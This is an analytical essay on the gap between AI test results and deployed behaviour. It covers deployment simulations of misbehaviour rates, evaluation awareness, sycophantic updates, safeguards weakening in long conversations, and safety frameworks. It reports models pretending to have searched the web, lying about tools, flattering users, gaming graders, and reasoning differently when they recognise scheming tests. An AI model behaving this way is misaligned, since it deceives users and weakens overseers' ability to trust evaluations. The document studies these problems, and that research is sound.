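The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as forecast.

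Across all 20 categories in the paper's appendix, GPT-5.4 misbehaved more often than the simulation forecast in 12 of them, less often in seven and at the forecast rate in one. A split of 12 to 7 could easily be chance, but the simulation underestimated the rate by more than a factor of 1.5 in nine categories and never overestimated it by that much. All the categories went through the same software, though, so a single fault could have caused several of those nine large errors.

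The shortfall was small in absolute terms. The 20 forecast rates add up to 1,222 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rates to 1,444, a difference of about 0.2 percentage points.

The grader's mistakes may also make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000, and some misbehaviour truly occurs at a rate of 1 per 100,000 in the simulation and 5 per 100,000 in use. The measured rates would be 11 and 15, so the forecast would appear to be off by a factor of 1.4 when it was actually off by a factor of five. This matters most for the rarest categories, several of which had rates below 10 per 100,000.

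### Predicting changes

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. OpenAI already had a test for this, Challenging Prompts, which uses real requests that caused earlier models to misbehave and covers nine of the content categories. In 13 cases, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

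Part of that lead comes from the extremism category. Challenging Prompts found no extremist replies from any of the models, so it predicted no change three times and was wrong each time. Without extremism, the score is nine against seven out of ten. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate hardly changed, it is 20 against 16.

Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting the rate itself, because the researchers compare one simulation with another and a constant bias cancels out. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the observed rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulations correctly predicted an increase, though both simulated rates were too low.

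Deployment simulation did not beat the simplest forecast overall, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score on the statistical measure the team had chosen in advance was slightly worse. The forecasts registered before the release did no better on this comparison.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation gave the more accurate forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was less accurate mostly where the rate changed little. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change. Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by at least that factor, and five of those eight got the direction of the change right. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which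 could not have been guessed from the old rate. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they rose by a fifth.

### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The error then splits in the same way as the firm's shortfall did, with multiplication in place of addition:

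$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{replay of old conversations}}{\text{replay of new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{replay of new conversations}}{\text{observed}}$$

The first fraction reflects the change in what people asked, and the second reflects the gap between the simulation and the live product. That gap was the main cause of most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the simulated environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed theirs.

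The result is encouraging because a software fault is easier to fix than a wrong guess about users. However, it comes from one family of models released within eight months to much the same public. A new tool or a new kind of customer could change users' requests far more.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and websites that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with Codex. A judge model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had access to the original run, the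 code as it stood that day, past tool results and read-only network services. The test measures how realistic the simulated runs look. The paper also includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but no observed rates to check them against.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work. Old public chats contain little such work. A firm that has kept its own past requests may be better able to predict a model's behavior than an outside auditor,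 since it can replay them with any model it is considering.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they don't look like tests. A model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They also looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others oversee or grade the model.

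| Source of the transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |

In each of the six groups of standard tests, the copy recognised 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

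These figures show that GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use when asked. They don't show that it was considering the distinction while it worked, and its reasoning on the mathematics problems almost never mentioned it. They also don't show that its behaviour changed. To test that, researchers would have to give a model the same task with and without the cues and compare what it does. The paper's closest evidence comes from a monitor, another model that read GPT-5.2's reasoning and rated from 0 to 4 how far awareness of an alignment test had influenced its decisions. The average rating was 1.14 on the scheming tests and almost zero in real use. These ratings are the monitor's assessment of the reasoning, which may not fully account for what caused the behaviour.

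The average for the scheming tests also combines very different rates. One of the 15 sets, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, accounted for more than half of the transcripts. The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 43.68% of that set's transcripts, but in none of the transcripts from eight other sets.

If awareness does change behaviour, it would probably raise a model's score on a safety test, because a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well. The effect on a coding score is harder to guess. A model that thinks about the grader might write code to satisfy hidden tests at the expense of readability, which would raise its score without making it more useful. Metagaming appeared in 29% of SWE-bench transcripts, which makes this plausible, but nobody can calculate its effect on the benchmark score from that figure.

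### Updates that passed their tests

Companies sometimes publish accounts of releases that went wrong. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated evaluations had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

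The trial measured users' approval, through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and flattery can raise approval. That limited its value as a predictor, even though trials with real users on their own requests should be among the best available. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the update on, and believes this probably made the problem worse. The training and the trial therefore shared a bias toward flattery, and a bigger trial with the same measures would probably have produced equally reassuring results.

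Anthropic's account of Claude Code in March and April 2026 describes a similar failure of testing. At least one of three faulty changes was live on all but about six days between 4 March and 20 April. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning after finding that the lower setting was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Customers disagreed, and the company reversed the change after five weeks. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, caused no visible loss in several weeks of tests. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after the complaints, and one showed a 3% drop. A single run of that evaluation might also have missed the drop, because scores can vary by that much between identical runs.

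The bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. Few tests imitate the idle sessions that triggered it. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic has since said more of its staff will use the exact version that customers get.

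Users' accounts were much harsher than a 3% drop would suggest. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". These accounts and the 3% figure could both be accurate, because the figure is an average over a whole evaluation and covers only one of the three changes. Anthropic published no figure for the other two. People whose sessions hit the memory bug would have seen far worse performance than the average, and they had the most reason to complain.

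### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The model might direct someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide were then suing the company, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted him.

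OpenAI didn't say how often this happened. Longer inputs generally make models less reliable, but in this case they weakened a safeguard, and a test made of single messages would not reveal that.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave figures for an updated GPT-5 on deliberately difficult test conversations and in live use. In the table, a failure is a reply that does not fully follow OpenAI's guidelines. The test columns come from OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the reductions in those columns are calculated from OpenAI's compliance rates.

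| Subject | Failures in the test, old model | Failures in the test, new model | Reduction in the test | Estimated reduction in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

In two of the three subjects, the model improved less in use than in the test. The comparison is rough because the live figure for suicide and self-harm includes the effect of safeguards added outside the model, and OpenAI warns that failure rates on its difficult cases don't represent average traffic. Still, this is one of the few cases where a company has published both the improvement it measured in testing and the improvement it observed in use.

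OpenAI also built a test from long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on it. In May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for threats to other people. If the 50% is a relative increase, the earlier rate was at most 67%. In that case, the May test must have been much harder than the October one or covered different situations. Neither figure measures how often the safeguards fail for real users in long conversations. Deployment simulation could help estimate this, because it keeps the whole conversation up to the reply it tests, even when the conversation is long.

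### When the served model differs from the tested one

A score can also come from a different version of the model than the one released. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The entry, which Meta had labelled an experimental chat version, ranked second, but it was not the model that people could download. When LMArena later tested the downloadable model, it ranked 32nd.

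An open-weight model's performance also depends on the company hosting it. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the same competition mathematics problems to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b through different hosts. The model scored 93.3% on several hosts, 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% on the lowest-scoring host. Hosts may compress the model to save memory, run older software or apply different default settings. A buyer can check for such differences cheaply by sending the same few hundred questions to each host before signing a contract.

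Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for equal quality on all of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that kept it from meeting that aim in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output on Google's chips, and the third came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip.

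Such faults can be hard to see in an average. Suppose a model normally resolves 60% of issues, and a bug cuts that to 30% for 16% of requests. The overall rate falls only to about 55%. Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about.

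Companies still report faults of this kind. OpenAI's status notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API services on 27 October 2026. Minutes after posting it, OpenAI was still investigating and had given no cause, so customers could not yet tell from the notice whether answers had become worse or only slower.

### What incident records leave out

All these company accounts begin with a complaint or a visible failure. For example, OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, but its long explanation is about the one it withdrew. Such accounts can show that a kind of failure exists and sometimes what caused it, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens because they don't count the uses that passed without incident.

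A widely used model can draw thousands of genuine complaints even when it behaves exactly as its evaluations predicted. OpenAI says its simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in spring 2025. If each person sent one message a week, a failure at that rate would happen 2,500 times a week.

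Other failures produce no complaints. A user who gets the right answer to a sum has little reason to notice that the web search described in the model's reply never happened. Unexpected successes also go unrecorded, since people don't file a report when an agent finishes a job they thought it couldn't do.

Automatically searching all the traffic introduces a different error, because false alarms can outnumber correct detections when the target is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in every 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thinking. A detector that caught all 50 but wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would produce about 1,050 alerts in those 100,000 messages, and fewer than 5% of the alerts would be correct. OpenAI cautions that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Bengio and colleagues find that cases of crimes using AI-generated content, such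 as fraud and blackmail, are well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited.

A firm can avoid most of these problems in its own records by writing down the success rate it expects, drawing tasks at random from everything its agents attempt, and having someone judge the results by a fixed standard. With 200 tasks and a true success rate near 60%, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. That sample would be too small to detect a 3% drop, but it would easily reveal a fall from 60% to 34%.

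## How often models fall short and how often they exceed their tests

In most of the comparisons so far, the model scored lower than it had on the test. This doesn't show that models usually fall short, because most of the researchers designed their studies to find a drop. To learn how often models fall short, someone would have to collect predictions without regard to how they turned out, then count how many were too high and how many were too low.

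### What a count would need

Someone would have to record each prediction before the outcome was known, specifying a model, a use and a number. They would then measure the outcome for the same model, with the same definition of success, over a period fixed in advance. Williams and colleagues did this for misbehaviour in ChatGPT, measuring GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after its release. The period matters because misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next.

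The count would also need a minimum error size, because almost every prediction is off by some amount, and chance alone would make about half of the small errors overestimates and half underestimates. With about 200 independent predictions, researchers could usually tell a 60:40 split from an even one.

No published study appears to have counted how often language models perform worse in deployment than their tests predicted and how often they perform better. Benchmark researchers often skip even the easier step of comparing their results with those on similar benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* records 160 cases in which they made this comparison and 294 in which they did not.

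*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 studies of one industrial benchmark and seven earlier agent benchmarks. It proposes ranking agents by "predictive validity", the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks used for testing and their ranks on new tasks. This would help a buyer choose between agents, but it can't show whether agents score lower on new tasks, because the ranks would still match perfectly if every agent's score fell by 20 points.

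### The direction of the errors measured so far

The table below counts results from studies described earlier. "Worse" means a lower score than in the test or the easier condition, except in the last row, where it means more misbehaviour than forecast.

| Study | What changed | Comparisons | Worse | Better | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roig | Inputs of 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000 | 26 models | 25 | 1 | Median loss of 10.4 points |
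| Kim and colleagues | Sparser coding requests | 7 models | 7 | 0 | Average loss of 6.4 points |
| Laban and Hayashi | Instructions split over several messages | 15 models | 15 | 0 | Average loss of 39% of the score |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Requests in Chinese instead of English | 5 models | 5 | 0 | Losses of 15 to 41 points |
| Xi and colleagues | Messier workspaces | 2 models, 3 changes each | 6 | 0 | Losses of 3 to 15 points |
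| Deng and colleagues | Private code instead of public code | Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 | 2 | 0 | Losses of 26 and 34 points |
| METR | Maintainers' review instead of tests | 5 models | 5 | 0 | Average loss of 24 points, adjusted |
| Bean and colleagues | People using a chatbot instead of the model alone | 3 models | 3 | 0 | Average loss of at least 60 points |
| OpenAI | Safety improvement in live use instead of in a test | 3 subjects | 2 | 1 | From 24 points lower to 4 higher |
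| Williams and colleagues | Real ChatGPT use instead of a simulation | 20 categories | 12 | 7 | Median error of a factor of 1.5 |

The first eight rows add up to 68 losses and one gain, but a buyer can't conclude that models fall short 68 times out of 69. In nearly all of these studies, the researchers took away information, added clutter or applied a stricter standard, so a gain would usually have meant that a model did better with less help. METR assumed that code that failed the tests was not a valid fix, so before the adjustment its reviewers could only lower a score. None of the eight studies gave models clearer requests than the benchmark did, although some firms write very good tickets. Some models also appear in several rows, so the 68 results are not independent.

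The table omits harness comparisons because their direction depends on which harness counts as the test. It also omits the agent scores that Guo and colleagues predicted from ordinary benchmarks, because fitting predictions to a group of models almost guarantees that some will score above their predictions and others below.

The last two rows come from study designs that could easily have found a gap in either direction. Williams and colleagues also give retrospective forecasts for two earlier releases. They list nine content categories for each model, which makes 27 comparisons across the three releases. Misbehaviour was more common than forecast in 18, less common in eight and equal to the forecast in one. If the results were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. They are not fully independent, so this is weak evidence that forecasts tend to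 be too optimistic, and it covers only one company's consumer chat product.

### Medical imaging as a comparison

There are published counts of how often models fall short of or exceed their tests in medical imaging, but not for language models. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from scans. Researchers had tested each one on their own data and on data from elsewhere.

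| Loss on outside data, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Algorithms | Share of the 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 70 | 81% |
| At least 0.05 | 42 | 49% |
| At least 0.10 | 21 | 24% |

The share that fell short therefore ranges from a quarter to four-fifths, depending on the threshold. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, another review, found an average loss of 6% in 77 comparisons, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The two reviews probably include some of the same studies, so the second adds fewer than 77 new comparisons.

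Gains may be rare partly because high scores leave little room for them. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a model based on brain recordings that rose from 99.7% to 99.9% on outside data, when the most it could have gained was 0.3 points. A model based on voice recordings fell from 0.98 to 0.78, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The review reasonably classes a model that dropped from 97.5% to about 96% as having kept its performance, but a count of "any loss" would include it.

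The 81% figure can't serve as a base rate for chatbots. An imaging algorithm does one narrow job, and in 44% of the studies in *Radiology artificial intelligence* the data came from a single hospital. Language models learn from far more varied material, and people use them for far more varied tasks. But the imaging results show that performance losses can greatly outnumber gains even when the new setting isn't deliberately harder.

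### Released models that did better than their first tests

Evaluations also have a long record of underestimating models. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions. This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on one set of school maths problems and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set. Current reasoning models work step by step without being told, so adding the sentence no longer helps much.

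*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such techniques, including better prompts, tools and harnesses. It expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have improved the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold one, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

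In 2024, Palisade Research reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that a simple agent solved 95% of a set of hacking puzzles written for secondary-school students. Earlier studies had reported 29% and 72%. Better elicitation explains only part of the difference, because Palisade allowed several attempts per puzzle and the 29% came from a different company's model.

More recently, in February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, test environments and token limit for its version of SWE-bench Verified, then retested important models already on its list. It reports that their performance improved "significantly" but gives no before-and-after figures. Because it changed all three at once, nobody can tell which one had been lowering the models' scores.

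Several studies described earlier do give figures for the same model.

| Study | Model | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code instead of the standard harness | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| Xia and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | Regular summaries of a long context | 33.8% | 49.0% |
| Sous | GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected physics questions and grading | 47.3% | 78.7% |
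| Zheng and colleagues | GLM 5.1 | Software that produced the code patch for the model | 19.3% | 71.2% |

These cases show that a model's first test score can be 10 to 50 points too low, but they don't show how often this happens, because all of them are examples of gains. The gains also had different causes. Claude Opus 4.5 worked better with different software, while the physics correction mostly gave GPT-5.6 Sol credit for answers it had already got right.

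All four gains came from better testing. There is much less direct evidence of models exceeding their scores in use. In one trial described earlier, people with a source document did better than the model they were using, but that result partly reflects their own ability to read the document.

### Forecasts of the next models

Forecasters make a different kind of error when they misjudge how good future models will be. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

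Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most. In August 2025, Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which its AI agents had found.

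Other forecasters did much better on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 40.7%. The median forecast was 60% for a test of simple computer use, where models reached 72.6%, and it was 20 points too low on a security benchmark. These forecasts were also too low, but by far less than Todd's account suggests.

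Older forecasts have a mixed record too. Six years after a survey asked 352 AI scientists to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their overall view of progress "just right". But the blog Planned Obsolescence found that most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January forecast of time horizons looked too conservative by early March. The author also at first concluded that AI had beaten a forecast about publishing in a top mathematics journal, but later found the case more ambiguous, which suggests that scoring a forecast can take some judgement even after the event.

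Todd gives two reasons for having forecast too little progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly scores rise from a low base. At a rate that doubles a score from 2% to 4% in one period, a score of 10% would rise to 20% in the same time, but someone who expected another two-point gain would predict only 12%.

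The audits of SWE-Bench Pro showed that benchmark scores can rise for reasons other than ability, so some of the surprise may reflect leaked answers. But leaks can't explain proofs that nobody had found before, or the growth in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. Superforecasters expected that revenue to reach an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July.

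### How people can make both errors

A firm that overestimates its current model can then underestimate the next one. Suppose this year's model scores 60% on a benchmark, and the firm expects it to resolve 60% of the firm's issues, but it resolves only 38%. The firm therefore guesses that next year's model will resolve 45%. That model scores 90% on the benchmark and resolves 65% of the issues. The firm overestimated the first model by 22 points and underestimated the second by 20, even though the gap between the benchmark score and the share of issues resolved grew slightly, from 22 points to 25.

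In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers expected AI tools to save them time, but the tools slowed them down. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by its second trial, although it calls the data unreliable. Anyone who assumed the first result would hold for later tools would probably have underrated them.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026, even though benchmark scores far exceeded their forecasts. One possible reason for the small effect is that models do less in ordinary work than their scores suggest. But firms also take time to adopt a technology and reorganise around it, so the economic figures can't show how much of the delay comes from models falling short.

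### What tilts the record

Developers tend to publish their best result, which makes a later shortfall more likely even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer tries ten settings that would each resolve 60% of issues in the long run, and tests each on its own sample of 500 issues. The best of the ten will score about 63.4% on average, by luck. A buyer who uses that setting on similar issues should expect 60%, which is 3.4 points lower even though neither the model nor the work has changed. The same thing happens when a buyer picks the top-scoring model from a group with similar scores.

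Records of use also tend to miss tasks that a model could do even though its tests suggested otherwise. For example, a firm might consider giving an agent 100 kinds of task, but assign only the 60 that its tests suggest the agent can do. If a tenth of the passes and a tenth of the failures on those tests are wrong, the agent will fail at six of the 60 assigned tasks and could have done four of the other 40. The firm will record the six failures but not the four missed successes, because it never assigned those tasks.

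An ability can also stay hidden because testers usually move on to newer models and may never try a better harness on an old one. Epoch AI retested only selected models after its upgrade. Safeguards can hide abilities too. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If those safeguards work, ordinary use won't show whether the tests had understated the ability.

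Studies of elicitation have the opposite bias. A researcher who tries 20 prompts and finds one that doubles the score can publish that result and may not mention the 19 that did nothing. Starting from a weak harness also makes any improvement look larger. Striking results are easier to publish in either direction, whether a leading model fails at a simple task or a small change triples its score. The published examples therefore probably exaggerate the size of both errors, and collecting more of them won't show which is more common.

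### The likely direction by type of task

When a model codes in a firm's own projects, it will more likely than not fall short of its developer's best published score. Real requests usually give less detail than benchmark problems, and reviewers reject some code that passes tests. A prediction is more likely to be too low if the model was tested in a plain harness and the firm uses a product built for the model. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points in Claude Code, which was more than the average loss from less detailed requests, so the two effects could cancel out.

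The best evidence suggests that members of the public who ask a model for medical advice do much worse than the model alone. That evidence is one trial of 2024 models in a general chat window, so the gap could be very different for a current health product. Professionals can check a model's output and add their own knowledge, and their results with it can be better or worse than the model's own.

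Models probably exceed their test scores most often on hard problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and security puzzles. Low initial scores leave room for improvement, and users can retry until the checker accepts an answer. If a model has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 10% on a test that allows only one. In practice the gain is smaller, because repeated attempts often fail in the same way.

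OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in consumer chat were too optimistic somewhat more often than they were too pessimistic, though chance could explain the difference. Nobody has comparable counts for agents at work, where Bengio and colleagues describe performance as "jagged", with models excelling at some hard tasks and failing at easier ones. A firm could therefore see the same agent do better than its tests predicted on some tasks and worse on others, and an average over all its tasks might hide both errors.

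## Why safety work attends more to upward surprises

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gave shortfalls a prominent place by including distribution shift among its five research problems. Their example was a cleaning robot whose habits from an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. They worried particularly about systems that fail confidently, such as a diagnostic program so sure of a wrong answer that nobody passes the case to a doctor. Amodei now runs Anthropic, whose safety policy, like those of its main competitors, focuses mostly on dangerous abilities that testers might miss.

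### What the safety frameworks require

In documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, developers describe how they manage severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them and lists capability thresholds first among their shared features. A threshold describes a capability that would make a model a severe risk, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

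The table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | Precautions against underestimating an ability | Requirements for reliability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Treats any one round of testing as a lower bound; uses the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses | Measures how well each safeguard works against a minimum standard |
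| Anthropic | Investigates the case for risk; chooses outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead | Keeps safeguards against weapons misuse at least as robust as its existing ones |
| Google DeepMind | Sets alert thresholds that leave a safety buffer; assumes others may try harder than its testers to draw out an ability | Assesses the safeguards on models that reach a threshold |

All three developers want their safeguards to work, but because of the documents' scope, none of these provisions concerns whether a model does a customer's job as well as its benchmark scores predict. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, among other conditions. A coding agent that resolves 34% of a firm's issues instead of 60% would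 fall far short of these criteria. On its web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind promises models that "remain reliable, thoroughly tested, and aligned", but the framework itself covers severe risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian rules, treats reliability as a possible sign of risk. Its lowest risk tier for loss of control describes a model that can "reliably complete complex, multi-step tasks", and the next tier describes one that can reliably evade detection. This makes sense because a model that often fails partway through long tasks would also struggle to carry out a long attack.

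Public guidance is more balanced. The EU's code of practice tells developers to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, but also lists unreliable performance among the propensities they should consider. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be suitably accurate and robust, and their providers must state how accurate they are. The US government's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) describes validity and reliability as the base for every other quality of a trustworthy system. Bengio and colleagues give reliability its own section of about five pages, compared with seven on cyberattacks and eight on loss of control.

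Developers' policies on severe risk emphasize upward surprises, but public guidance emphasizes them much less. Developers still put enormous effort into making models reliable enough to sell. But neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's requires the company to forecast how well a model will do ordinary work and then check the forecast.

### Unequal costs

The simplest argument for the emphasis is that underestimating a dangerous ability could cost far more than overestimating a useful one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that tests underestimate a model in a way that costs 100 units, and a 60% chance that they overestimate it in a way that costs 2. The expected costs are:

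$$0.10 \times 100 = 10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.60 \times 2 = 1.2$$

The underestimate is one-sixth as likely as the overestimate but accounts for more than eight times as much expected harm. The overestimate would account for more only if the underestimate's probability fell below 1.2%. The harms differ so much partly because a firm can redo a failed task or cancel its contract, but nobody can recall a released pathogen.

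However, the result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose a severe harm costs $200 billion, in line with OpenAI's definition, and a shortfall costs a firm $1 million. A 10% chance of the severe harm has an expected cost of $20 billion, which equals the combined expected cost to about 33,000 firms that each face a 60% risk of a shortfall. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected cost is $200 million, which about 330 such firms would match. The lower probability may be closer to the truth for any one model, because an underestimated ability does damage only if somebody uses it and the other safeguards fail. People who disagree about the emphasis on upward surprises often disagree about this probability.

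Safety researchers also can't tell from expected harm alone where more work would do the most good. In the first example, a project that removed 5% of the larger harm would prevent 0.5 units, while one that halved the smaller harm would prevent 0.6. Researchers would also need to know how much each kind of work reduces the risk.

### Tests as lower bounds on ability

A model that completes a task has shown that it can. A model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or more attempts. If *S*(*e*) is the model's score under elicitation method *e*, its ability *A* is the best score that any method could produce:

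$$A = \max_e S(e) \geq S(e_{\text{test}})$$

Testers try only some of the possible methods, so they can miss an ability that a model has, but in principle they can't find one it lacks. The cases described earlier, where a better harness or prompt raised a released model's score by 10 points or more, show that testers do miss abilities in practice.

Google DeepMind reasons that its evaluations have to be conservative because other people may put much more effort than its own testers into drawing out a dangerous ability. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to use models for that, and it can also look at how much its models speed up its own work. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

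The inequality holds only if the test score is sound, and leaked answers can inflate that score. OpenAI also acknowledges that a high score on its automated tests doesn't establish that a model has reached a threshold, because those tests measure only a proxy for the dangerous ability.

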